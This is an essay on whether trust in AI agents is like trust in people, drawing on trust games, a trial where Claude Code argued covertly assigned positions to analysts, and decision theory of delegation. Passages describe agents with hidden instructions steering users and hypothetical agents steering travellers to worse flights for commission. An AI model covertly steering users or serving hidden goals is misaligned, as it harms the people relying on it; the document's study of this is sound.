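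It's less clear what the moral scores add. On a view like Gambetta's, which treats trust as risk assessment, they are just another prediction of what the drone will do, because a drone that ignores moral norms is more likely to bomb a school. To show that moral trust is more than prediction, researchers would have to find that people trust one drone less than another even when they expect both to hit exactly the same targets.

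These differences make questions about "AI" in general hard to interpret. In a global survey of 48,340 people, almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but they trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. In a survey of 10,000 people in 20 countries, people were more afraid of AI in a job when the abilities they expected it to have didn't match those the job required.

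People also lose trust in an algorithm quickly when it makes mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy. This could be sensible, even if it seems harsher than how they judge each other, because a program is more likely than a friend to repeat a mistake.

### The same machine, different trusters

Researchers measure how readily people trust others with statements such as "most people can be counted on to do what they promise to do". They also measure how readily people trust automation, including robots and self-driving vehicles. Everett and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.45 between the two in England, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives about 0.20, so differences in trust in people account for about a fifth of the differences in trust in automation. The correlations in Germany and Singapore were weaker.

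Some researchers think that trust in technology develops from a broader readiness to trust people. The English figure fits this idea, but it could also arise because some people agree with any favourable statement. A correlation well below 1 doesn't show that there are two kinds of trust either, because two equally trusting people may have had very different experiences with their cars.

People with attachment anxiety, who worry that those close to them will reject or abandon them, report lower trust in several AI systems. This suggests that trust in a machine is more than an estimate of its accuracy, since a fear of rejection would be unlikely to affect such an estimate. But anxious people may simply expect more things to go wrong.

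Average trust also varies widely between countries. A systematic review of over 500 studies in 62 countries put Spain at 47.39 and Malaysia at 79.80 on a 0–100 scale. Singapore and Iraq were also high, Germany and Japan were low, and the United States and Canada fell in between. The review attributes the differences to cultural values, such as how comfortable people are with uncertainty and unequal power, and to how much experience people have with automation.

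Everett and colleagues warn that such comparisons are hard to interpret. The people sampled in one country may be less typical than those sampled in another. People in some countries may also prefer the top of any scale, or understand a question differently, so that the same answer doesn't indicate the same attitude. For example, two travellers might be equally willing to give an AI agent their card, but one rates this willingness 60 out of 100 and the other 75. The 15-point gap would then reflect only how they use the scale. Studies in different countries may also have asked about different machines. If many of the Spanish studies concerned hiring software and many of the Malaysian ones medical software, the difference in software would account for some of the 32-point gap.

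The surveys may measure trust in governments as well as trust in AI. Other international studies found higher trust in AI in emerging economies such as Nigeria, India and Egypt, and Everett and colleagues suggest that people there may trust their governments to regulate it.

Similar scores can also have different causes. In one experiment, participants from the United States and India trusted AI to a similar extent. Americans trusted it less if they worried that algorithms overlook what is distinctive about each person, while Indians' trust depended on how familiar they were with the algorithm. The two groups had different grounds for trust but could still have had the same attitude.

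### Better odds from a person than from chance

People may react differently to the same loss when a person causes it. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) compared two games with the same structure to find out whether trusting a stranger is just like taking a risky bet.

*How to explain risky choices in trust games* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) describes two games. In the trust game, the first player could keep $10 or hand it to a stranger, who then received $30 and could either split it evenly or keep $22 and return only $8. In the Risky Dictator game, chance, rather than the stranger, chose between these two outcomes.

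Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked first players for their minimum acceptable probability, which is the lowest chance of the good outcome at which they would give up the certain $10. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, this is the p at which

15p + 8(1 − p) = 10

so p is 2/7, or about 29%. A more cautious player would want a higher chance, but if only money matters, the figure should be the same in both games.

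Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* reports that people generally wanted a 30 to 40% chance of a good outcome when they played against "nature", and a higher chance when a person decided, as in the trust game. The gap was 10 to 20 percentage points in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil. The researchers call this demand for better odds from a person *betrayal aversion*. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues compared a trust game with an equivalent risky choice in those three countries and in China, Oman and Turkey, and found the same general pattern.

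A low opinion of strangers can't easily explain the gap, because the players stated the odds they would need, not the odds they expected. Someone who thinks that only one stranger in five would split the money has a good reason to keep the $10, but no reason to demand higher odds from a stranger (50%) than from chance (35%). Avoiding betrayal can also cost money. If 45% of strangers would split the money, handing it over is worth $11.15 on average, so a player who insists on 50% and keeps the $10 gives up an average of $1.15.

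It's less clear that "betrayal" is the right word. The stranger hasn't promised anything, so on Hawley's account keeping $22 would be greedy but not untrustworthy, just as shooting someone in the lawless desert would be wrong but not untrustworthy. The players may simply dislike being taken advantage of. Some may also have named 50% because they think at least half of people ought to be fair, not because of how much they expect unfair treatment to hurt.

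Holton's climber has an extra reason to prefer a partner's hand to an equally reliable rope, whereas the players in these experiments preferred the equivalent of the rope. But the players were dealing with strangers whom they met for a single game, so they had no relationship to build and could still be exploited. It therefore seems that people don't always want better odds before they rely on a person rather than a thing, and that the effect of a person's involvement depends on who that person is.

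The gap still creates a problem for the view that trust is only an estimate of the odds, because the odds and the money were the same in both games. A defender of that view could add that people also take the pain of betrayal into account, but would then have to explain why the same $8 is more painful when a person chose it. The natural explanation is that people can hold the choice against that person.

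### A machine as the second player

We could test whether a machine is more like the stranger or more like chance by having it play the trust game. Some researchers have adapted the game this way, with a person deciding how much to send and an AI system deciding how much to return. Everett and colleagues point out that an AI system is unlikely to value money as people do, which makes the results hard to compare with those from games between people.

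A stranger who keeps $22 gains at the first player's expense, but a program may have nothing to spend the money on. If the program's owner gets the money, the first player may be deciding whether to trust the owner. The amount sent is also an unreliable measure of trust, since people may send money to a stranger partly out of kindness. Someone who sends $8 to a person and $5 to a program may trust them equally but not want to give a program a gift.

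Measuring minimum acceptable probabilities would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could tell people that a stranger, a program and a random draw each produce the fair split equally often, and that any money withheld goes to the same place in all three cases. If people demanded the same odds from the program as from the draw, they would be treating the program as a gamble. If they demanded the same odds from the program as from the stranger, they would probably be acting as if its choice could wrong them.

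In *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, Vanneste and Puranam predict from theory that whether people trust a machine as they trust a person depends on how much agency it seems to have, meaning the capacity to think, plan and act. When a machine seems to have more agency, people see it as more capable, which increases their trust. They also pay more attention to whether the machine itself is trustworthy and less to whether its designer is. And they expect it to hurt more if the machine lets them down, which reduces their trust.

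Suppose a travel company replaces its fixed script with a chatty assistant called Robin. The traveller thought the script had an 88% chance of booking correctly, just above the 87% they needed to make it worth using. Robin seems cleverer, so they put its chance at 91%. But because Robin talks like a person, they would feel more cheated if it failed than if the script did, and they now need a 93% chance. They therefore refuse to use Robin, even though they think it more likely than the script to book correctly. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, which summarises the theory, warns developers that giving a machine a name and a voice can backfire in this way.

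The same article describes the shift from designer to machine this way: "The more animated the puppet, the less noticeable its strings are." When the script booked the wrong month, the traveller complained to whoever wrote it. If Robin makes the same mistake, the traveller may blame Robin and give less thought to the company, even though only the company can give a refund. Everett and colleagues describe a similar worry that calling AI systems trustworthy shifts responsibility from the people who develop them to the systems themselves.

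In an earlier draft of their paper, Vanneste and Puranam make a stronger claim about the nature of trust. They point out that research on trust between people assumes that the truster sees the other party as having agency, and that trust is otherwise undefined. Research on technology doesn't need this assumption, and so uses the word "confidence". If that is right, the traveller had confidence in the script and may now trust Robin, even if the two run on the same code. The traveller's attitude changed because the program seems different to them. This would be a kind of object-dependence, but one that depends on the truster's beliefs about the object.

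The theory might also help to explain why the review found mixed evidence that people trust an AI system more when they are told how it works, although many expect that they would. According to INSEAD Knowledge, people are more likely to see agency in a machine they don't understand. An explanation could therefore make a machine seem more predictable but less like a person, and these changes could have opposite effects on trust.

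### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

People may misreport whether they trust an AI system, so it helps to watch them work with one. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*.

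Fifty analysts who specialise in working out causes from data each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much an advice service had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. They then recommended expanding the service or ending it. The analysis required four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, not to falsify any data, and to switch to the other option if the data clearly supported it.

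The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if their agent favoured it than if it favoured the alternative. A coin flip also set the agent's leaning on the final recommendation, but the effect was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. However, the agent's leanings on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

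Much of this may have been deference by analysts who had little to lose from it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, says the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Someone with no preference between two reasonable methods loses little by accepting a suggestion, just as the traveller would lose little by letting a friend choose between two equally good flights.

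But the agent also changed people's minds. When it disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, 60% of them switched, compared with about 7% when it agreed.

Even this may not be trust, because the agent gave honest arguments, and people can accept a good argument from someone they distrust. Everett and colleagues note that researchers often describe changing one's mind after a recommendation as persuasion rather than trusting behaviour. Herdagdelen and colleagues likewise leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Giving some analysts the same arguments in an unsigned note would help to separate the effect of the arguments from that of trust in the agent. If these analysts switched as often as the others, the arguments would explain the switching without any trust in the agent.

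A report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), adds that analysts who reported less trust in AI were not reliably less influenced, and neither were those with more experience or a higher opinion of their own expertise. A trial of only 50 analysts could have missed modest differences. But if the finding holds, the trust people report in surveys has little to do with whether they follow an agent's advice.

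When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that anyone had set the agent's views in advance.

The analysts weren't necessarily hiding anything, because people who have to justify a method usually give reasons for it without mentioning who suggested them. Someone who learned a statistical rule from a teacher wouldn't normally name the teacher. Nguyen's account suggests another explanation, which is that people build the things they trust into their own thinking and stop noticing them. If the analysts had absorbed the agent in this way, learning about the coin flip should feel like a violation, whereas if they had merely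 accepted some good arguments, they could be untroubled and say that the arguments are still good.

In a simulated drone strike that Everett and colleagues discuss, people who had help from AI felt less responsible for their decisions than people who had none. The analysts, by contrast, seem to have claimed the recommendation as their own. One possible reason for the difference is that people are more willing to share blame for a death than credit for a competent report.

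A more basic limitation is that nobody in the trial worked with a human colleague who argued for one side, so it can't compare trust in machines with trust in people. KIberblick compares the result to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion, which psychologists described in 1974 and which occurs without AI. A confident colleague might also have got their way 86% of the time.

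The trial had other limits. It used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Just under a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. The agent also had instructions to argue for one side, but agents tend toward certain choices even without such instructions. An agent with no assigned side made the same five choices in 91% of test runs.

The analysts had good reason to rely on the agent's code. According to 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The analysts had much less reason to let the agent choose between two defensible methods, but they don't seem to have distinguished between trusting its code and trusting that choice.

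People also defer when the machine is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to respond. The experiments used questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Having the advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to decline, whether or not they had asked for it. They answered more questions but were right about a third as often as people without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. When correct answers earned a reward and wrong ones a penalty, people followed the advice less and declined more often, though still far less often than people who had no AI. So at least some of this deference was a choice about how much effort to make.

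### Experts and novices with the same agent

The trial varied the agents' leanings but not the task. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) kept both the agent and the task the same and looked at differences between the people. The researchers watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use a coding agent for 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave.

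The data didn't show who had left, so participants had to invent a stand-in. Without guidance, the agent tended to build this stand-in from the same facts it then used to predict it. The resulting model looked very accurate but gave no information about who would leave. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 made this mistake without noticing, including four whom the study classed as experts.

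Before starting, participants answered four questions about how much they trusted AI and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those who reported more trust and comfort felt more confident in their work at the end (a correlation of 0.68), more engaged (0.62) and more satisfied with the AI (0.53). But their work was no more complete or valid.

The researchers also compared how involved people said they would be with how involved they were, on a five-point scale from leaving everything to the agent to keeping full control. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. The novices' average gap was just over one point. On average, the eight experts were about as involved as they had said, though three were less involved and five were more involved. One designer described their usual approach as led by the human, then sent only two prompts, one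 of them a copy of the brief. The designer finished with a complete report but couldn't explain how the model worked.

Some of the gap may arise because the question was about people's usual work rather than an unfamiliar task. The differences between individuals are more revealing. Another designer had the lowest trust score of all, but knew too little about data science to do the job alone. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it," the designer said. "But I need to." The designer then left the implementation to the agent, relying on it without trusting it, like Baier's shopper. One data scientist with a high trust score worked closely with the agent because the data was unfamiliar, while another handed everything to it and didn't inspect its reasoning.

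Participants' behavior predicted the results better than what they said. Those who kept more control understood their own work better afterwards (correlation 0.73) but completed less of it (−0.59). Experts averaged 51% on understanding and novices 22%, though three of the eight experts scored zero.

The sample was 20 people from one company, so these figures can only suggest patterns. Expertise and trust are also hard to separate, because experts tended to trust the agent more and only one of them had a low trust score. But the one designer who delegated without trust is enough to show that delegation doesn't require trust.

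### What would show a difference in kind

People delegate for many reasons besides trust, so researchers can't measure trust just by counting how often people hand over a task. In one die-rolling experiment in the review by Everett and colleagues, people were more likely to cheat if they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. They may have valued the algorithm because they could blame it. People also report trusting self-driving cars more for others than for themselves, which suggests that they sometimes express trust more readily when they won't face the risk.

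A trust rating on a questionnaire can mean several things. Someone who gives an agent 8 out of 10 may be describing its accuracy, its apparent honesty or their own willingness to use it. The same rating could come from a forecast of what the agent will do (Gambetta's account of trust), an unquestioning attitude (Nguyen's) or reliance on its goodwill (Baier's), so we can't use average ratings to decide which account is right.

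An experiment could come closer by having the friend, the equally reliable script and an AI agent with the same record each book the wrong month. Researchers would have to make sure that people thought each mistake equally likely to recur, then record whether people used each of the three again and whether they wanted an explanation, an apology or a refund, and from whom. If people wanted an apology from the friend and the agent but not from the script, that would be good evidence that they expect some machines to answer for what they do. The studies above measured parts of this, but none both equalised the evidence of reliability and recorded what people wanted after a mistake.

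We could learn something about the nature of trust from such an experiment, because trust is an attitude and what people's attitudes include is partly psychological. If nearly everyone who says "I trust my agent" also expects it to answer for its mistakes, a philosopher can't reasonably say that they only rely on it. But the result would not show that the agent *can* answer for anything. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's players could be right to resent a stranger who kept $22, since the stranger chose to. Someone may feel the same resentment toward a program that made the same split, but whether it is fair depends on the program.

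## When is it rational to let another agent decide?

Players in the trust game wanted better odds from a stranger than from a random draw, although the money was the same. Whether that was irrational depends on what people should consider when deciding whether to trust. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, argues that they need to know the same three things as a gambler placing a bet: how much they could win, how much they could lose and the chance of winning.

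### Trust as a bet

One of Coleman's examples is a Norwegian shipowner who phoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, on a Friday afternoon. An Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend's delay would have cost him at least £20,000. The manager at Hambros arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract or paperwork. For Coleman, trusting the shipowner was an action, not just a feeling of confidence. The bank gave him control of money he could use for his own benefit, and it stood to gain if he was trustworthy and to lose if he wasn't.

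Suppose the truster gains G if the other party comes through and loses L if it doesn't, and the chance that it comes through is p. Trusting has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L, so a truster who neither seeks nor avoids risk should trust when

p > L / (G + L)

The traveller's 87% break-even chance came from this rule, with $60 to gain and $400 to lose. Suppose instead that the trip costs $360 and handing over the booking would save $40 worth of time. Then p must exceed 360/400, or 0.90. If betrayal by the friend would bother the traveller as much as losing another $140, L rises to $500 and p must exceed 500/540, or about 0.93. The threshold for a script stays at 0.90, because a script can't betray anyone. A traveller who thinks the friend and the script are each 92% likely to succeed should therefore use the script. By this rule, people who want better odds from a person than from chance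 may be rational.

The friend's threshold could also be lower. If half of the friend's failures would be honest mistakes, a failure costs $430 on average and the threshold is about 0.915, which the friend meets. If relying on the friend also strengthens the friendship, as it did for Holton's climber, and the traveller values that at $20, the threshold falls to about 0.88, which is below the script's. The same rule applies to the friend and the script, with different gains and losses.

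Third parties can change these inputs too. The bank in Amsterdam paid the shipyard because it trusted Hambros, which would have owed it the money if the shipowner had defaulted. Such a guarantee reduces the truster's possible loss. If a card company would refund $270 of the traveller's $360, the threshold drops from 0.90 to 90/130, or about 0.69. An adviser who vouches for someone changes only the truster's estimate of p and risks only their own reputation for good judgement.

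The inputs to Coleman's rule can also be wrong. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing schemes tell stories that make the downside of recruiting friends and family look like a benefit. A recruit who believes the stories and joins has applied the rule correctly to inputs that the recruiters distorted.

### Whose opinions to use

Coleman's rule works best when the truster knows what the task is. Someone who lets an AI agent plan a whole trip doesn't know which choices will come up, so it matters more whether the agent's opinions are generally a better guide than their own. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that deferring to an expert means preferring to give the expert power of attorney, so that the truster would rather have any decision made with the expert's opinions than with their own. "Expert"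 here covers both people who know more than the truster and things like the truster's evidence and the objective chances.

The usual account of deference is a principle called Reflection. Let π stand for the truster's probabilities, P for the expert's probabilities, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ for one particular set of probabilities that the expert might have. Then for any claim q,

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q)

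Once you learn what the expert thinks, you should think the same. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70%, you should too.

Reflection fails when experts doubt their own expertise. Suppose the traveller wants to defer to whoever at the travel agency knows most about fares. That person is Mina, but she is only 70% sure of it. If the traveller learns that the expert holds a set of opinions that only Mina holds, the traveller can be certain that Mina is the expert. But Reflection also requires the traveller to adopt all of Mina's opinions, including her 70% confidence that she is the expert. Nobody can be both certain and 70% sure of the same thing, so Reflection makes it impossible to defer to anyone who might have such doubts.

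New Reflection avoids the contradiction. It requires the truster to adopt the opinions that the expert *would* have on learning that they were the expert's:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | P = ρ)

Mina would then be certain too, so she and the traveller agree. But Dorst and colleagues show that this principle permits deference to experts who are always wrong. Suppose the traveller thinks the airport train is equally likely to be running or cancelled, and knows that an "expert" is always 80% confident of the wrong answer. If the traveller learns that the expert is 80% confident of a cancellation, the traveller will be certain that the train is running. The expert would also be certain of this on learning their own opinion. This satisfies New Reflection, but if the expert placed an even $1 bet for the traveller on whether the train is running, the traveller would lose every time. The traveller would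 break even on average by choosing at random.

Dorst and colleagues' own principle, Total Trust, is weaker than Reflection and stronger than New Reflection. Given that the expert's estimate of a quantity X is at least t, the truster's own expectation of X must be at least t:

Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here Eπ is the truster's expectation, E is the expert's, and the condition must hold for every quantity and every threshold. If the traveller learns that Mina expects a fare to fall by at least $50, the traveller must also expect a fall of at least $50, but needn't expect the same figure. This excludes the expert who is always wrong about the train, because learning that this expert is at least 80% confident of a cancellation makes the traveller certain that the train won't be cancelled. The condition also allows Mina to have doubts. The traveller learns only that her estimate is above a threshold,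 and if Mina didn't already know this, learning it should move her estimate further above the threshold, not below it.

Requiring this for every quantity rules out cases that would be allowed by a simpler requirement, that the truster be confident of a claim whenever the expert is. Dorst and colleagues found one such case. A bet pays $29 in one outcome and loses $3 or $13 in the others. The truster gives these outcomes probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, and so expects to lose 26 cents. The expert has one of three sets of opinions, which give the bet an expected value of $6.90, $0.30 or $0.60, so the expert is bound to accept it. The truster follows the expert on every yes-or-no question here, but still wouldn't want the expert to decide about the bet.

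### Why Total Trust amounts to delegation

Dorst and colleagues prove that a truster has Total Trust in an expert if and only if, for every decision, the truster would be at least as happy to let the expert make it as to make it alone. With two options, it's fairly easy to see why Total Trust is enough. Let X be how much better flight A is than flight B for the traveller, in dollars. The expert picks A when the expert's estimate of X is at least 0. By Total Trust, a traveller who learned that the expert had picked A would expect A to be at least as good as B. The same reasoning applies if the expert picks B. The full proof covers any finite number of options.

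Total Trust is necessary because if it fails for any quantity, we can construct a choice that the truster shouldn't hand over. Suppose the traveller expects a ticket to be worth only $40 given that the expert values it at $50 or more. Suppose also that the expert values it at $50 or more half the time and at less than $45 otherwise. If the choice is between the ticket and $45 in cash, the expert will take the ticket half the time and the cash half the time. Letting the expert choose is then worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 45 = $42.50 to the traveller, who would do better to take the cash every time.

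Dorst and colleagues show that, for any one quantity, a truster has Total Trust in an expert's estimate exactly when the truster expects it to be more accurate than their own, or at least as accurate if the two are sure to be the same. The truster must expect this on every measure in a broad class, none of which gives people an incentive to misreport their estimates. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) looks for a similar result using measures that score all of an expert's estimates together.

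### An expert in one field only

Few experts deserve to make all of your decisions. Dorst and colleagues point out that you might defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. They therefore define a local form of Total Trust, limited to quantities that depend on the answer to one question. The local form differs from Reflection even when experts have no doubts about their own expertise.

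One of their examples, with a story added, shows how. A forecaster gives the chance of a storm that will ground all flights. The traveller expects a forecast of 100% a quarter of the time, 60% half the time and 0% the remaining quarter. Forecasts of 100% and 0% are always right, but a storm follows only half of the 60% forecasts. The traveller should therefore put the chance of a storm at 50% after hearing a forecast of 60%, so Reflection fails.

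Local Total Trust still holds. If the traveller learns only that the forecast is at least 60%, the chance of a storm is (0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5)/0.75, or about 67%, which is above 60%. If the forecast is at most 60%, the chance is about 33%, which is below 60%. The traveller should therefore be willing to let the forecaster make any decision whose outcome depends only on whether there is a storm.

For example, suppose a flexible ticket costs an extra $55 and saves the traveller $100 if there is a storm.

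| Who decides | When the traveller gets the flexible ticket | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller, without a forecast | Never, since a 50% chance of saving $100 is worth only $50 | $0 |
| The forecaster | When the forecast is 60% or 100% | $8.75 |
| The traveller, after hearing the forecast | Only when the forecast is 100% | $11.25 |

Whatever the ticket costs, letting the forecaster decide is better than or as good as deciding without a forecast. But it's better still to hear the forecast and then decide, because the traveller knows that forecasts of 60% are slightly too high. Total Trust is a reason to prefer an expert's judgement to one's own uninformed judgement, but not to stop thinking once the expert has spoken. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI systems that outperform human experts. It warns that blind deference could lead people to rely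 too much on systems with biases or hidden errors, and defends a "total evidence" account of when to defer. The traveller can't combine the forecast with their own knowledge, however, if an agent books flights overnight without asking.

None of this gives the forecaster authority over which hotel to book, or over choices that depend on both the weather and how much the traveller would mind missing a meeting. Dorst and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that local Total Trust always goes together with willingness to delegate decisions about the same question.

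### When the agent wants something else

In all of these results, the expert chooses using their own opinions but the *truster's* values. Mina might know which flight the traveller would prefer and still book the other one because it pays the agency more. In that case, Total Trust in her opinions doesn't give the traveller a reason to let her choose.

Suppose a traveller can pick the better of two flights 75% of the time and an AI agent can do so 95% of the time. But in a share s of cases, the agent deliberately steers the traveller to the worse flight. A traveller who uses the agent then gets the better flight in 0.95(1 − s) of cases, which is more than 75% only if s is below 1 − 0.75/0.95, or about 0.21. If the agent steers more often than that, the traveller does better choosing alone, even though the agent makes only a fifth as many mistakes when it tries to pick the better flight.

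Steering does less harm when it is unrelated to which flight is better. Suppose the agent picks whichever flight pays a commission in a share s of cases, and this is the better flight half the time. The traveller then gets the better flight in 0.95(1 − s) + 0.5s of cases, and delegation remains worthwhile until s reaches about 0.44.

Both thresholds assume that every choice matters equally, but an agent that earns commission might steer mainly on expensive trips. Suppose it steers the traveller to the worse flight on 10% of trips, and that choosing the worse flight loses the traveller $300 on those trips and $20 on the others. A traveller who chooses alone and is wrong a quarter of the time loses an average of $12 per trip. With the agent, the average loss per trip is $0.90 from honest mistakes and $30 from steering. So the traveller should not delegate, even though s is 0.10, less than half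 of 0.21.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends the work on Total Trust to agents with different values. It proves that willingness to delegate *every* decision requires near-perfect agreement. The agent must share every preference between options that the traveller would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. Delegating only some decisions requires much less agreement. For example, people use financial advisers who charge more than they would like, because the advice is worth more than the fee.

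One of their examples has the same structure as the flight calculation. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −$5, $3 or $8, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she chooses for herself, she opens it and gets $2 on average. If Bob chooses for her, he first learns one of the two amounts that aren't in the box. This would raise her average to $2.33 if he wanted what she wants. But Bob is equally likely to value opening the box at $4 more or $3 less than she does, which lowers her average to about $1.92. Since that is less than $2, she should choose for herself.

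An agent may also have options that the truster lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she may come across any of three kinds of box and he may come across two further kinds, both of which always pay. Alice would get about $0.67 per box on average and Bob $1.90, so she could pay him anything less than $1.23 per box and still gain. Reach can even outweigh hostility. If the traveller can find only $400 fares and the agent has access to fares between $300 and $350, the traveller saves at least $50 however badly the agent chooses. Reach can also make things worse, since an agent with access to the traveller's savings can make mistakes that an agent with a $400 limit can't.

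These results assume that both parties have consistent beliefs and goals and choose whatever has the highest expected value. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this is rarely true in practice, especially for AI systems built on neural networks. They think delegating everything would be at least as hard to justify for systems whose goals are unclear, which seems right. The assumption is more of a problem for the results that favour delegating, because the traveller can't calculate how much harm an agent's bias will do without knowing roughly what the agent is biased towards.

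### Successors

An AI agent might hand over decisions to a later version of itself, or to a new agent that it builds. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when it would be content to do so. On their definition, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. The two can be the same agent at different times, so by this definition too, Ulysses didn't trust his later self.

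Early work on this question concerned agents that act only on what they can prove. Before handing over to a successor that uses the same axioms and rules of proof, such an agent would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this claim is provable here, then it is true" only for claims that it can already prove. So the agent can't approve the successor's reasoning in general. It would have to prove each of the successor's conclusions itself, which would remove most of the reason for having a successor. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but each later successor would have to be weaker still.

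Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't apply in the same way to agents that reason with probabilities. This removed the obstacle but didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. Demski and colleagues try to show that they would. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, so they do whatever they would have committed to before learning what situation they were in.

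In one thought experiment, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being disposed to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. But once an ordinary agent sees heads, it has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would want to modify itself so that it would pay on heads, which means it doesn't trust its later self. An updateless agent pays on heads anyway, so it has no reason to modify itself.

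An agent that chooses a complete plan for every situation at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its rewards depend only on its behaviour. Any plan that includes self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it, and so earns the same reward. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles every decision and leaves no later decision-maker to trust. In realistic cases, the truster can't predict what the other party will do and has to trust it on more general grounds.

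Demski and colleagues therefore turn to an agent that chooses one action at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a green or a red button on two occasions, with no memory of the earlier choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, it will press red, although green both times would be better. It would then have reason to modify itself. They prove that the agent never strictly prefers self-modification if its choices can't conflict in this way and some other conditions hold. The agent must know that its later choices will come from the same decision rule, but it needn't know what they will be. Each modification may change its response to only one situation. The agent's estimate of how well its later choice will turn out must also be at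 least as high as if it already knew the best choice.

The theorem depends heavily on the last condition. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. An agent this confident in its later choices already has most of what we would ordinarily call self-trust, so the theorem explains little about where such trust comes from. Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces the last condition with one that allows errors, provided the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update*, a follow-up paper by Demski drops the assumption that self-modifications always work as intended.

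Demski and colleagues hope to apply the same definition to people who trust AI systems and to AI systems that trust people, for example by letting themselves be shut down. MATS, a research training programme where Demski is a mentor, says Demski starts with an agent that trusts itself because this case is simpler. It is also the most favourable case, because the two parties have the same values and decide in the same way, neither of which the traveller can assume about a booking agent.

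Not wanting to modify someone also seems neither necessary nor sufficient for trust between people. The traveller may trust a friend completely with the booking and still wish the friend were more punctual. The traveller probably doesn't want to change how a stranger on another continent plans holidays, but not because the traveller trusts the stranger.

### One rule for every pair

Coleman's rule applies to friends, banks and scripts alike, but this doesn't show that trust is the same relation for every pair of parties, because the rule also applies where nobody is trusting anyone. For example, a farmer follows it when she sows early because the chance of a late frost is low enough. Likewise, a truster can have Total Trust in the objective chances, which can't wrong anyone. Dorst and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't analysing an everyday notion of deference. These models describe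 good decisions under uncertainty, whether or not the decision involves trusting someone.

The models restrict who the parties can be, but not in the ways that accounts of trust between persons do. Total Trust requires the trusted party to have estimates, so it can apply to a forecasting program but not to a rope. Herrmann and colleagues add that the party must have goals, and Demski and colleagues require it to make decisions. None of these models requires the party to care about the truster, make a commitment or answer for a failure.

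Coleman's rule and the flight calculation both leave out why an agent makes mistakes. Suppose two booking agents each pick the better flight 76% of the time. One is honest but not very good at choosing. The other could pick the better flight 95% of the time, but steers customers to the worse one in a fifth of cases because its owner earns a commission. If their mistakes are equally bad, both methods give the same result for the two agents. But a traveller who finds out about the commissions has a complaint against the second agent's owner beyond having got a worse flight.

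One could add this to the model as a cost, like the $140 for betrayal. The rule would then favour the honest agent, as it should. But such a cost only measures how much the traveller would mind being steered. It doesn't explain why they would mind that more than bad advice given in good faith, or show whether they would be right to. A model that takes the difference between the two agents as an input can't also show that they call for the same kind of trust.

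## How should people decide how far to trust an AI agent?

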